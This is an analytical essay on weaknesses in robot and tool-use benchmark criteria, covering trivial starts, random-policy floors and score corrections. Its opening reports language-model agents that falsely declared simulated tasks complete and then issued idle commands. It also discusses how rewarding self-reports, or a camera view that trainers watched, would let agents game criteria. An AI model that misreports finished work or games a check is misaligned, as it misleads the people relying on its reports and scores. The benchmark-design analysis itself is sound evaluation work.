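Language-model agents can also declare that a task is finished. If the benchmark accepts this claim as proof, the agent can succeed most easily by making it. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 84 simulated robot tasks and gave no credit for such claims. Its checks use the simulator's state and the events of the episode.

In a block-sweeping task, Kimi K3 declared the work complete at step 861. It then made 69 calls that only changed the height of an empty arm, and the episode ended at step 1,000 with the blocks still not swept as required. In another episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to drive a robot to a stove. It claimed to have arrived because the stove was visible and close and the robot seemed to be touching the counter. After a prompt to continue, it moved the robot again, then decided no more movement was needed.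 It spent the last 105 steps sending zero-speed commands, and the robot never met the criterion.

These are two episodes out of 420, and Yang and colleagues use them to illustrate how runs fail, not to estimate how often. Neither counts as gaming, because the claims earned nothing and there is no sign that training had favoured them. Such claims would be a way to game the criterion if a developer used the model's own report as the reward. Training would then favour convincing reports, much as it favoured a convincing view of the hand in the grasping example.

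In *Mind2Act World*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed their evaluator to account for false declarations and repeated actions. An agent gets credit only if the required physical conditions hold, and repeating an action earns more credit only if it satisfies a new requirement. They tested three language-model agents in 900 episodes each. GPT-6 Astra chose to stop in 460 episodes, only one of which was a success. Gemini 4 Argon chose to stop in 829 episodes.

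If the benchmark had counted every voluntary stop as a completed task, Astra's success rate would have been about 86% instead of 34.6%, and Gemini's at least 92% instead of 4.7%. But many of these stops were not claims of success. Astra often stopped after the arm's motion-planning software rejected the positions it requested, which looks more like giving up. The stops also cannot be a habit learned from the benchmark's evaluator, because the agents were not trained on the benchmark.

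An agent can satisfy a weak criterion through repeated attempts, without making any false claim. If an action has a 5% chance of satisfying the criterion and failed tries carry no penalty, 20 independent tries give a 64% chance of at least one success. An agent that presses every button in turn will eventually press the right one, and the episode will count as a success if the criterion checks only whether that button was pressed.

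Whether this counts as gaming depends on the task. In the card-matching task in *Mind2Act World*, turning over two cards that don't match is valid exploration, because people play the game that way. In another task, the robot has to press a lit button within a few seconds. G0.5, a policy trained on demonstrations, failed that task 190 times, and in 88 of those failures it did not change its response when the light changed. Repeatedly pressing the same button might have met the criterion if the evaluator had ignored timing and wrong presses.

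### Exploit or valid solution

Researchers can reasonably disagree about how to judge pushcut. Li and colleagues call it a more efficient solution and compare it to the new reasoning strategies that language models have developed during reinforcement learning. They attribute it to the simple reward, which is the same for grasping and pushing and so leaves the agent free to find unexpected methods.

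There is a good case for this view, since the instruction to move a can specifies where the can should go, and a push gets it there. Demonstrations show one way of doing a task, but nobody told the model that it was the only acceptable way. Among other benchmarks, *RobotWorld* explicitly accepts different strategies that satisfy the same conditions, and *Mind2Act World* explicitly accepts any sequence of actions within the task's rules. In FetchPush, pushing is even the intended skill. The view also fits the definition from *Specification gaming*, which refers to the intended outcome but not the intended method.

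One argument for calling pushing an exploit is that it can mislead people who rely on the score. A team choosing a kitchen robot may take success at moving cans as evidence that the robot can pick things up. Pushing works on a clear, flat table, but it would fail if the can had to go onto a shelf or over an obstacle, and it might tip over a full cup. A thousand demonstrations that all use a grasp are also some evidence of what the task's designers intended. The other task's name adds to this evidence, because "place" suggests picking an object up and putting it down more strongly than "move" does. The reader on LessWrong noted that people don't want to tell an agent how to do its task but still want the task done correctly.

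One way to decide is to ask whether the task's author would accept the result after watching the episode. The table-moving policy would fail this test, because the goal in FetchPush is to move the box to a location on the table, and the box hasn't moved across it. The grasping agent would fail too, as long as the author could watch from the side. The author needs to see more than the view used to reward the agent in training, because the people who trained it watched it and were fooled.

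Pushcut probably passes the test. Tianxing Chen, first author of the RoboTwin 2.0 paper, also co-authored *SimpleVLA-RL*, which presents the behaviour as a success. This is about as close as the published record comes to the task author's verdict. The verdict isn't entirely independent, because someone who develops a training method has a reason to welcome whatever raises its score. In a fairer test, the task author would judge the behaviour before learning the success rate.

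An author who accepts the push can keep the criterion but should describe the score as measuring the ability to move objects, since it no longer shows that the robot can grasp them. Otherwise, the author should be able to name the missing condition and add it. *HANDFUL* (2026) uses this stricter kind of criterion for a robot hand that must hold one block while pushing another. The pushed block must finish within 0.03 m and 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of its goal, with the hand still grasping the first block. Dropping the first block would free more fingers for pushing, but the episode would fail.

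## Episodes that are solved before the agent acts

In some episodes, the starting state already meets the success criterion, so the agent is credited with a success without affecting anything. The *trivial-start rate* is the share of episodes that begin this way. To measure it, a researcher loads each starting state, checks it against the criterion before the agent acts, and counts how many pass.

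A related measure is the success rate of the *zero-action policy*, which outputs zero at every step. It counts trivial starts, but also episodes in which something reaches the goal by itself, such as a block that begins slightly above the table and drops into place. The effect of a zero action depends on the environment. If an arm's actions are changes of position, a zero action keeps the arm still. In PointMaze the action is a force, so a point that begins with some speed will coast and may cross the goal. Under first-hit success, the zero-action success rate can therefore be higher than the trivial-start rate but never lower.

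Solved starts raise all scores and push them closer together. Let t be the trivial-start rate and s a controller's success rate in the other episodes. If every solved start counts as a success, the reported rate is

S = t + (1 − t)s.

If 40% of episodes are solved before the agent acts, a controller that solves 20% of the remaining episodes scores 52%, and one that solves 50% of them scores 70%. The second controller solves two and a half times as many of the remaining episodes, but it looks only moderately better from the scores alone.

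### When chance puts the object on the goal

Suppose a benchmark places an object and a goal independently at random in a square of side L, and counts an episode as solved when the object is within ε of the goal. The fraction of episodes that start out solved then depends only on r = ε/L.

Let u and v be the gaps between object and goal along the two sides of the square, as fractions of L. For two random points on a line of length 1, the gap u has density 2(1 − u), so small gaps are more likely than large ones. The two directions are independent. The trivial-start rate is therefore the integral of 4(1 − u)(1 − v) over the quarter disc where u² + v² ≤ r². Over that region the integral of 1 is πr²/4, the integrals of u and of v are each r³/3, and the integral of uv is r⁴/8. Adding them up gives, for r up to 1,

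P = πr² − (8/3)r³ + r⁴/2.

The first term is the area of the success circle divided by the area of the square. The other two terms correct for circles that extend past the square's edge.

With a 5 cm threshold and a 30 cm square, r is 1/6 and about 7.5% of episodes are solved before the agent acts. A 2 cm threshold would give 1.3%, and a 10 cm threshold 26%. The rate grows roughly with the square of the threshold, so a loose threshold in a small workspace produces many of these episodes.

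FetchPush, the box-pushing task described earlier, is close to this model. Its code draws the goal from a 30 cm square centred on the gripper's starting position, and the threshold is 5 cm. It draws the box from the same square but tries again whenever the box is less than 10 cm from the gripper. This leaves a hole in the middle that takes up 35% of the square. Boxes in the hole would have had the highest chance of starting on the goal, 8.7%, because a 5 cm circle around them never crosses the edge. Without them the rate falls to

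(7.53% − 0.349 × 8.73%) / (1 − 0.349) ≈ 6.9%.

The code makes sure the box starts away from the gripper but doesn't check its distance from the goal, so about one episode in 15 should start already solved. In FetchPickAndPlace, a related task, the code places half of the goals in the air, which roughly halves the rate.

### A measured rate on Cube

In *LeCompass*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three controllers on 1,000 full episodes of Cube, where a robot must pick up a cube and carry it to its target. They applied the usual 4 cm rule at every moment, including the first. They also counted the episodes that began outside the target region and reached it later.

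| Controller | All successes | Reached the target after the start | Already solved at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner aimed at the final goal | 37 | 1 | 36 |
| Planner given waypoints from the recording | 43 | 7 | 36 |
| LeCompass | 869 | 833 | 36 |

The last column is the difference between the other two. It is 36 for every controller, as expected, because they all had the same starts. The trivial-start rate is therefore 3.6%, about what the formula gives for a square 35 cm wide.

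The planner aimed at the final goal scored 3.7%, almost entirely from episodes that were already solved at the start. It touched the cube in 569 episodes but never picked it up. The score therefore did not reflect even a weak ability to move cubes, though it would have looked respectable next to a competing method that scored 2%.

An evaluation can count the 36 episodes as successes, count them as failures, or exclude them, and the choice matters much more for weak controllers than for strong ones. LeCompass scores 86.9% if they count as successes, 83.3% if they count as failures, and 86.4% (833 of 964) if they are excluded. Counting them as failures also limits a perfect controller to 96.4%. The weak planner scores 3.7% if they count as successes and 0.1% under either of the other two rules.

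In a smaller comparison, Shi and colleagues did exclude episodes that were already solved at the start. They gave a planner 192 candidate action sequences and either executed the first one or used a learned model to choose the best. Executing the first sequence succeeded in 33 of 500 episodes, and choosing with the model succeeded in 127. Without the 14 episodes that were already solved, the counts were 19 and 113 out of 486, which raised the ratio between the two success rates from less than four to about six.

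### Zero-action scores in ten environments

Many benchmarks take both the start and the goal from one recording, and the share of episodes already solved at the start can then be far higher. *LeWAM* measured the zero-action policy in ten simulated environments, with 50 episodes for each of three random seeds. In nine of them, the goal was the recorded state 25 steps after the start, and the controller had 50 actions. In the tenth, TwoRoom, the goal was 100 steps ahead and the controller had 150 actions. Scoring was first-hit, meaning that an episode counted as a success if it met the criterion at any step.

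The paper also ran the policy on the task from start to finish. The set of tasks also includes Puzzle, a panel of nine buttons; ToolHang, which requires placing a tool precisely; Transport, in which two arms pass objects to each other; and DrawerCleanup.

| Environment | Average recording, in steps | Zero-action success, goal from the recording | Zero-action success, whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
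| Cube, original criterion | 201 | 42.7% | 4.7% |
| Cube, with gripper check | 201 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| ToolHang | 480 | 22.7% | 0% |
| TwoRoom | 92 | 7.3% | 0% |
| PointMaze-Large | 1,000 | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Reacher | 201 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Transport | 408 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Scene | 200 | 2.7% | 0% |
| Puzzle | 200 | 0.7% | 0% |
| Push-T | 125 | 0% | 0% |
| DrawerCleanup | 291 | 0% | 0% |

On Cube, a robot that did nothing passed 64 of 150 episodes because the cube was already within 4 cm of its goal position. *LeWAM* also required the tip of the arm to come within 4 cm of its position in the goal image. With this requirement, a robot that did nothing passed only 4 of the 150 episodes.

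The whole-task figure for Cube is the same in both rows because the gripper check applies only to goals taken from a recording. That figure, 7 out of 150 episodes, is within sampling error of the 3.6% from the larger *LeCompass* test. This suggests that nearly all zero-action success on the full Cube task comes from trivial starts rather than from cubes that move unaided.

The gripper check doesn't apply to ToolHang, where doing nothing scores 22.7%. LeWorldModel, combined with a standard search over action sequences, scored 35.4% there, and the new LeWAM system scored 94.7%. If both were credited with the episodes that need no action, they solved about 16% and 93% of the rest. On Transport, LeWorldModel scored 2.8%, no better than the 3.3% for doing nothing. LeWAM's lead is real on both tasks, and larger than the raw scores show.

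### Why short goal offsets cause this

Robot recordings consist largely of moments when the object isn't moving. The arm travels to the cube, closes the gripper, carries the cube, lets go, and moves away. Only the carrying changes the cube's position. Cube runs at 20 steps per second, so a goal 25 steps ahead is 1.25 seconds away.

Suppose a scripted robot repeats a cycle of 100 steps in which the cube sits still for 60 and moves for 40. A start is trivial if it and the goal fall in the same still stretch. With a goal offset of 25 steps, this is true for 36 of the 100 possible starts. With an offset of 50 it is true for 11, and with an offset above 60 for none, unless the robot brings the cube back to the same place. Some other starts are trivial because the cube has moved less than 4 cm. The real schedule will differ, but this invented one, with plausible timing, already gives a share near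 the measured 42.7%.

Push-T had the same 25-step offset but a floor of zero. Its criterion includes the agent's own position, and the agent in the recordings is nearly always moving. Short offsets raise the floor most when the criterion covers only an object that is often at rest.

The gripper check therefore corrected the score on Cube but left the episodes unchanged. In 60 of the 150 episodes, the cube is already in the right place and the robot only has to move its gripper to a given point, so these episodes test reaching, while the others test moving a cube. A further experiment in *LeWAM* shows how large the difference can be. It started every episode at the first frame of a recording and set the goal 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps later.

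| Controller | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWAM | 100% | 88.0% | 80.7% | 82.0% |
| LeWorldModel with search | 100% | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

LeWorldModel's score fell from perfect to zero when the goal moved from 25 to 50 steps, probably because the robot is still approaching the cube at step 25. In Shi and colleagues' full episodes, their system typically made its first pick at step 34. On a benchmark that used only 25-step goals, a system that can move cubes would tie with one that almost never does.

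The source of the recordings matters as well as the offset. Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, trained a model on recordings of a point mass moving through two mazes under random actions, but took their test pairs from expert recordings in which the mass crosses the maze. In the random recordings, the mass often got stuck in a corner, so the start and goal of a pair were close together. Jang and Ryoo warn that such pairs inflate the success rate, but they did not measure by how much.

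A longer offset would have been a poor substitute. A mass that takes n steps of length ℓ in random directions typically ends up ℓ√n from its start, while one that moves in a straight line ends up ℓn away. After 25 steps these distances are 5ℓ and 25ℓ. Doubling the offset doubles the directed distance but increases the random one by only about 41%, and walls reduce that increase further. After the switch, however, the test requires journeys that are rare in the training data, so poor results could come from that mismatch and not from the planner.

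Jang and Ryoo kept the original Cube criterion. Their default setting uses the same released recordings as LeWAM, with a 25-step offset and 50 actions, so its floor is probably also high. On Cube, their way of measuring distance to the goal showed no advantage over a random control, but a floor near 40% would have made a modest advantage hard to see.

### Unchanged databases in tool-use benchmarks

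The same problem occurs in tests without robots. In τ-bench (Yao et al., 2024), a language model plays a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. It talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to look up and change records. The evaluator compares the final database with the correct one and, in some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for required information.

Some customers ask for things that the company's rules forbid, such as a refund on a ticket that doesn't qualify. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that never reads the request produces the same final database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that only returned empty replies scored 38% on the airline tasks.

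On Cube, an episode that starts solved is an accident of sampling, and a designer can discard it. In the customer-service tasks, leaving the database unchanged is sometimes the right outcome, because a real agent has to refuse some requests. A test set without forbidden requests would favour an agent that grants everything. The fault lies in the criterion, which can't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that never responds.

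A designer could require evidence of the refusal, for instance that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why the refund wasn't possible. The designer could also write tasks in pairs, with one forbidden request and one nearly identical request that the rules allow, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing would then score zero, as would one that grants every request. The drawback is that the same number of conversations gives fewer independent test items. At the least, the designer can report the no-change tasks separately. This makes an agent that does nothing easy to spot, because it would score close to 100% on those tasks and close to 0% on the rest.

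### What solved goals do to training

Trivial goals also get into training data, mainly through hindsight relabelling, which turns later states into goals. Early in training, a robot arm moves mostly at random and rarely touches the object. If it touches the object in 5% of episodes, the object stays where it started in the other 95%, so nearly all the relabelled goals were already met before the robot acted.

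Examples in which the object never moves contain no information about how to push it. With a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, every action in the episode gets 0, so a learner can't tell a good action from a bad one. These examples also dilute the useful ones. If 5% of the relabelled goals involve any movement of the object, a batch of 256 training examples contains about 13 useful ones.

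The examples can be misleading as well as uninformative, because relabelling chooses the goal after the outcome is known. Suppose the arm sweeps past a block that is already on its goal, and such sweeps knock the block away half of the time. When the sweep misses, relabelling records a success for staying at the goal. When it hits, the new goal is often wherever the block ended up, so the knock is recorded as a success for reaching that place. Failures to stay put are therefore under-represented, and the learner underestimates the risk of careless motion near a finished block.

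Manela and Biess (2019), in *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization*, proposed removing misleading relabelled examples before the learner sees them. They combined this filter with a rule for preferring more instructive goals, and reported large improvements over ordinary relabelling in final success and learning speed. They tested the method in two simulated environments that they had built for the purpose, which is a favourable setting for it. The arithmetic above supports the filter as much as these results do, and it applies to any task where the robot has to touch an object before anything can change.

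Some of these examples should be kept if the robot must leave the object at the goal until the episode ends. The robot then needs some practice at not moving the object, which it gets when the object starts at the goal. A small, fixed share of these examples would probably be enough.

### What filters do to the set of tasks

Most fixes change which episodes are in the test, so a score after filtering describes a different set of tasks.

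Rejecting solved starts, as Kim and Sreenath do, changes the least. In the 30 cm square with a 5 cm threshold, it removes 7.5% of the pairs and leaves the rest in their original proportions. Many of the remaining episodes are still easy. About 3% of the objects need to move 1 cm or less, and about 20% need to move 5 cm or less, so an accidental nudge can still produce a success. The filter also depends on the threshold. A benchmark that reports success at 2, 5 and 10 cm should reject every start that passes at 10 cm, so that all three rates cover the same set of episodes.

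Requiring a minimum distance between start and goal also removes episodes that start near the goal but are not yet solved. In the same square, a 10 cm minimum would exclude 26% of the pairs, including all the small corrections that an assembly robot has to be good at.

*Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) sets strict rules for a test in which an agent has to travel to an object in a simulated house and then answer questions about the route. To succeed, the agent must be within 1.5 m of the object, and the object must fill at least 0.5% of the image. At the start, the object must be out of view and at least 4.5 m away if it is in another room, or 2.25 m away if it is in the same room. An agent that declares itself finished immediately therefore can't succeed, and in 200 test episodes it never did.

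However, a vision-language model that chose its own actions didn't reach any targets either. It travelled 1.03 m on average and got stuck in 172 of the 200 episodes. The filter had removed the successes that required no navigation, but every policy that had to find its own way scored zero, so the navigation score couldn't rank them. The zero was still informative, because with closer starts an agent that wandered a metre and stopped would sometimes have been within range of the target.

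The filter did not help with the questions. The agent answered 45.5% of them correctly, but the same model scored 45.4% without images, when it received only the question, the answer choices and the name of the target's room. Random guessing would have scored 33%. Many of the questions were in effect solved before the agent moved, and Garg and colleagues had to test the model without images to find this out.

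Navigation benchmarks also filter on the ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance. A ratio of 1 means that the agent can move straight to the goal. In Habitat, a widely used simulation platform introduced by Savva and colleagues in 2019, the episode generator's default settings discard start-goal pairs less than 1 m apart and most pairs with a ratio below 1.1. The remaining episodes have more corners and doorways, so moving straight at the goal seldom works. Open rooms and straight corridors are also rarer than in real buildings, so the success rate does not estimate how often a robot would complete ordinary trips around a house.

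Filtering episodes by the ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance can't replace a minimum distance. If the goal is half a metre away on the other side of a wall, the ratio may be 10 or more, and the filter would keep the episode as an especially hard case. But if success means being within 1 m of the goal in a straight line, the episode begins solved. Either a minimum straight-line distance between start and goal or a success criterion based on geodesic distance would fix this.

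When goals come from recordings, the usual remedy is a longer offset between the start and the goal. This worked on Cube, where moving from 25 to 50 steps separated two systems that had scored about the same. On Puzzle, a longer offset mostly made the test less informative. Taking no action solved only 0.7% of episodes at 25 steps, so there was little to fix. LeWAM scored 74.0% at that offset and LeWorldModel 10.0%, but at 75 steps both scored 4.0%. The best offset depends on how long the object in a task tends to stay still, and a designer can find it by running the zero-action policy at several offsets before testing anything else.

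Longer offsets also rule out short recordings. The average TwoRoom recording lasts 92 steps, so a goal 100 steps ahead can come only from the longer ones. Those may be recordings where the agent had the furthest to go, or where it took an indirect route.

A benchmark can avoid some of these side effects by including a range of distances and fixing the share of episodes at each. Garg and colleagues put 50 of their 200 test episodes in each of four groups, with reference routes through one, two, three, and four or more rooms. Scoring each group separately allows a test to include starts near the goal without mixing their results with those from longer trips, and readers can look up the score for the kind of trip they care about.

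## What random behaviour scores

A random policy usually succeeds at least as often as one that does nothing, because movement sometimes carries the agent or an object into the goal region. A benchmark's *floor score* is the success rate of a baseline that has no access to the goal, such as a random or zero-action policy.

### Reaching a goal by accident

Consider a point that moves at random along a line and typically ends up √T from its start after T steps. The goal is a distance D away, and any position within ε of it counts as success. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If we treat the motion as continuous, the chance that the point is in the goal region at the end is

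P(final) = Φ((D + ε)/√T) − Φ((D − ε)/√T),

and the chance that it is there at any moment is

P(first hit) = 2[1 − Φ((D − ε)/√T)].

The factor of 2 comes from symmetry. Once the point has touched the near edge of the region, it is equally likely to finish on either side of that edge, so twice as many paths touch the edge as finish beyond it. For a goal 10 units away, the formulas give these success rates:

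| Steps | ε = 2, final state | ε = 2, first hit | ε = 4, final state | ε = 4, first hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.7% | 11.0% | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| 50 | 8.4% | 25.8% | 17.4% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 9.7% | 42.4% | 19.3% | 54.9% |
| 400 | 7.0% | 68.9% | 14.0% | 76.4% |

Doubling the threshold roughly doubles the chance of finishing in the goal region. Extra time always raises the success rate under first-hit counting, but eventually lowers it under final-state counting because the point wanders away from the goal. A simulator that checks only once per step would miss some brief visits, so its first-hit rates would be slightly lower.

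Chance success falls quickly as more coordinates have to match. With 100 steps and a threshold of 4, one coordinate matches at the end 19.3% of the time. Two independent coordinates both match 3.7% of the time, three 0.7%, and five about 0.03%. First-hit counting raises the success rate less with several coordinates than with one, because all of them must match at the same moment.

In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed 64 preset action sequences from the start of each of 144 episodes per task. The sequences held one action constant, varied it at random or followed a wave, and none depended on the goal. In PointMaze, where the criterion compares two coordinates, at least one sequence ended in success in 88.2% of episodes. In Push-T, where it compares four position coordinates and an angle, the figure was 1.4%. Success was rarer in Push-T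 partly because the criterion compares more values, and partly because the agent usually has to touch the block in the right place.

### Random scores in ten environments

*LeWAM* ran a random policy in the same ten environments as its zero-action policy. Subtracting the zero-action score from the random policy's score estimates how much random motion adds.

| Environment | Random policy, goal from the recording | Gain over zero action, in points | Random policy, whole task |
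|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, original criterion | 44.0% | 1.3 | 6.0% |
| Cube, with gripper check | 4.7% | 2.0 | 6.0% |
| ToolHang | 26.0% | 3.3 | 0% |
| TwoRoom | 25.3% | 18.0 | 2.7% |
| Reacher | 12.0% | 8.7 | 12.0% |
| PointMaze-Large | 9.3% | 3.3 | 6.0% |
| DrawerCleanup | 6.0% | 6.0 | 0% |
| Scene | 2.7% | 0 | 0% |
| Transport | 2.7% | −0.7 | 0% |
| Push-T | 1.3% | 1.3 | 0% |
| Puzzle | 0.7% | 0 | 0% |

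TwoRoom and Cube both have high floors, but for different reasons. In TwoRoom, random actions scored 25.3% and doing nothing scored 7.3%, so movement accounts for most of the floor. The criterion there compares only the agent's position, and the agent had 150 actions instead of the usual 50. In Cube, random actions scored 44.0% and doing nothing scored 42.7%, a difference of two episodes in 150. A shorter time limit might lower TwoRoom's floor but would barely change Cube's.

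In Reacher the scores were 12.0% and 3.3%. Its goals come from recordings of a random policy, so they are places that random motion tends to reach. This probably doesn't fully explain the scores, because the random policy also scored 12.0% on the whole task. Random motion raised the score by 6 points even in DrawerCleanup, which has 24 action coordinates, so a robot with many joints can also succeed by accident.

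The gain is a net figure, because a random policy can disturb an object that would have reached its goal unaided. Under first-hit counting, it can't fail an episode that started solved. The negative figure for Transport is a difference of one episode, well within sampling error.

A second measurement in TwoRoom shows why a trained model's score needs to be compared with a random policy's. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* tested the released LeWorldModel with goals 25 steps ahead and 50 actions. The model reached 42 of 50 goals and a random policy reached 9, so the model was clearly helping. With goals 100 steps ahead and 150 actions, the same model reached only 7 of 50, or 14%. *LeWAM*'s random policy scored 25.3% with the same goal distance and number of actions. The two papers used different episodes, so the comparison is loose, but it is hard to take 14% as evidence of even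 a weak ability to plan that far ahead. The released model and one of two retrained versions also finished farther from these distant goals than random actions did. The other retrained version reached 80% of the goals, even though it was the least accurate of the three at predicting a single step, so the low score reflects the released model rather than the method in general.

### Random agents in navigation

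Papers on language-guided navigation have reported random scores from the start. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Room-to-Room benchmark, R2R, and tested a random agent that ignored the instruction, turned to a random heading and made five forward moves. The agent finished within 3 m of the goal in 13.2% of test episodes and came within 3 m at some point in 18.3%. The paper's trained model scored 20.4% and 26.6% on the same measures. On the main measure, finishing within 3 m, the random agent therefore did nearly two thirds as well as the trained model, while people scored 86.4%.

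The R2R environment made the random agent's task considerably easier. The agent jumps between fixed viewpoints, and the reference routes are four to six jumps long, so five forward moves take it roughly the right distance. It also can't waste moves by walking into walls. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) removed the fixed viewpoints and moved the routes into a simulator where the agent travels in 25 cm steps. There, an agent that picked a random heading and walked forward for the length of an average route succeeded about 3% of the time, compared with 16.3% in the validation buildings for the equivalent agent with fixed viewpoints.

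Wang and colleagues report that the best R2R success rates are above 85% in unseen simulated buildings, so a floor of 13% now matters little for the leading systems. It still matters for weak systems and for new benchmarks with generous time limits. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026), which allows up to 5,000 steps in some of its maze and building tests, uses random actions and a shortest-path oracle as its two references.

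### Correcting a score for its floor

Suppose an agent solves a share k of the episodes through skill and succeeds by chance at the floor rate b in the others. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)b, which gives

k = (s − b)/(1 − b).

Scores can be corrected for chance by rescaling them so that the random policy gets 0% and a perfect policy gets 100%. On Cube with the original criterion, the random policy scores 44%, so this correction turns a score of 70% into 46%. With the gripper check, the random policy scores 4.7%, and 70% becomes 69%. The same correction lowers the score of the trained R2R model of 2018 from 20.4% to 8.3%.

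The formula assumes that luck is as common in the episodes the agent can't solve as in the whole set. This is often false, because goals near the start are easier for both skilled agents and random policies. Suppose half of the goals are near and half are far, and a random policy reaches 40% of the near ones and none of the far ones, so the floor is 20%. An agent that reliably reaches every near goal and no far goal scores 50%, all of it through skill, but the correction lowers this to 37.5%. An agent that reliably reaches every far goal but reaches near ones only by luck scores 70%. The correction lowers this to 62.5%, although the agent reaches only 50% of the goals through skill.

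The assumption isn't needed when the random score comes entirely from episodes that start solved and scoring is first-hit, meaning an episode counts as a success once it first reaches the goal. In that case, the correction is the earlier formula for trivial starts, rearranged.

When success is judged only on the final state, an agent can start in a state that counts as solved and then move out of it. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two planners on 90 short tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, where the hand and the object had to end within 5 cm of their goals. The planners solved 75 and 80 tasks, and standing still solved 69. Subtracting those 69 from both the solved count and the total lowers the planners' scores from 83% and 89% to 29% and 52%. However, the corrected scores may not be the share of the other 21 tasks that each planner solved, because a planner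 may have moved the hand away from its goal in some of the 69. Comparing results task by task would show how many of the 21 each one solved.

Repeated runs also show how unevenly success can be spread over episodes. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) ran a trained robot policy 16 times from each of 720 fixed RoboCasa starts, changing only the random numbers that affect its choice of actions. A single run succeeded 64.3% of the time. If every start had offered the same independent chance of success, at least one of two runs would have succeeded from 87% of starts, and at least one of 16 from almost all of them. The actual figures were 68.3% and 77.4%, so most starts must have been either reliably easy or close to impossible for this policy. A random-policy floor averaged over such a mixture is a poor guide to how much luck matters in any particular episode, so it is better to run the random policy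 several times from each start.

An agent can also score below the floor, which makes the corrected score negative and not very meaningful. *GADAR* (2026) found this in classical planning, where a program looks for a sequence of legal actions that solves a puzzle-like problem. Choosing legal actions at random solved 88.3% of small instances of Miconic, a lift-scheduling problem, while an untrained neural network solved 2.6%. The network consistently favoured certain actions, so it explored too little to succeed by luck. *GADAR* therefore recommends crediting a trained policy only for what it achieves above the better of these two controls. On small instances of Visitall, where the task is to visit every square of a grid, random choice solved 99.7%, so a trained policy could do almost no better.

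Because the correction can err in either direction, a benchmark should report the raw score and the floor alongside it.

### A high score with an uninformative final choice

Random controls can also test one part of a system while leaving the rest intact. Zhang and Li's main experiment did this with two released world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM. As in Kim and Sreenath's planner, an action sequence scores well if its predicted outcome is close to the goal image. The experiment tested whether high success rates show that actions that score well are good ones.

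The planner samples many action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones and samples the next round from a distribution fitted to them. After the last round it executes the average of the best sequences. Zhang and Li reset the simulator and executed every candidate from the last round separately, so they could compare the top-scored candidate with one drawn at random. They did this with a small search of 5 rounds of 64 samples and with the search size used in the models' release, 30 rounds of 300. These are the results for JEPA-WM in 144 PointMaze episodes:

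| Measure | Small search | Large search |
|---|---|---|
| Success with replanning | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| Success with one plan | 61.8% | 77.1% |
| At least one final candidate succeeds | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Top-scored final candidate succeeds | 56.2% | 75.7% |
| Random final candidate succeeds | 34.0% | 76.9% |

After the large search, the top-scored candidate was no more likely to succeed than one picked at random from a pool that the score had already shaped over 29 rounds. In the first round of the small search, before any selection, a random candidate succeeded in only about 10% of episodes. The score therefore helped mostly by moving the whole pool towards better actions before the final choice.

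The remaining candidates were similar, but in 82 of the 144 episodes some succeeded and others failed. In those 82 episodes, the top-scored candidate succeeded 72.0% of the time and a random one 74.1%, so the score no longer separated good candidates from bad.

Replanning corrected many of the planner's mistakes. The agent executed five steps, observed where it was and planned again, six times per episode. With the small search, this raised success from 61.8% to 89.6%. A poor first plan often does little harm if it moves the ball in roughly the right direction, because the next plan starts from the ball's real position instead of the predicted one.

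The PointMaze criterion worked properly here. It requires the ball to be within 0.5 units of the goal at the last step, and the ball was there in 91% of episodes. But the agent reached that rate with replanning, so it doesn't show that the model ranks plans well. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs the ball to arrive, since replanning is a legitimate part of the method, but it does matter to someone who wants to use the score without replanning or decide which part of the system to improve. Zhang and Li recommend also reporting the single-plan success rate and a direct measure of ranking.

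Jia and colleagues found that the value of a model's choice of actions depends heavily on the task. For each of 168 tasks in Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they had the model choose from 30 action sequences taken from recorded demonstrations. DINO-WM's choice succeeded in 50% of tasks and JEPA-WM's in 52%, compared with 45% for a random choice. Executing the average of the 30 sequences, without using a model, succeeded in 76%. On Push-T, DINO-WM's choice from 900 candidates solved 69% of tasks, and only 73% had any successful candidate. The model's predictions were therefore the problem in Metaworld, while more searching was a sensible remedy for Push-T.

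A similar control helps when a system chooses between trained policies. The selector in *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) switches between six trained policies during an episode. It averaged 58% across 18 OGBench datasets, against 44% for the best single policy on each dataset. Switching at random at the same intervals scored 39%, so the gain came from the learned choice, not from switching itself. A policy that took random actions could not have shown this, because it would have removed the trained skills as well as the selector.

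### Controls that see only part of the input

A trained agent can outscore random actions without using the goal, by learning regularities of the benchmark such as how long routes usually are. A stronger control is an agent that receives the same training but lacks one of the inputs. In navigation, one such agent gets the instruction without the camera images, and another gets the images or a map of possible moves without the instruction.

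In *Shifting the Baseline* (2019), Thomason, Gordon and Bisk trained such agents on three datasets for navigation and question answering. Some beat the published baselines by as much as 29 percentage points. In *Are You Looking?* (2019), Hu, Fried and colleagues removed the visual features from two leading R2R models but kept the instruction and the layout of possible moves. In buildings not used for training, these models did better than the versions with visual features. A model can often follow an instruction such as "turn right and go to the end" from the layout alone, and the visual features had apparently made the models overfit to their training buildings.

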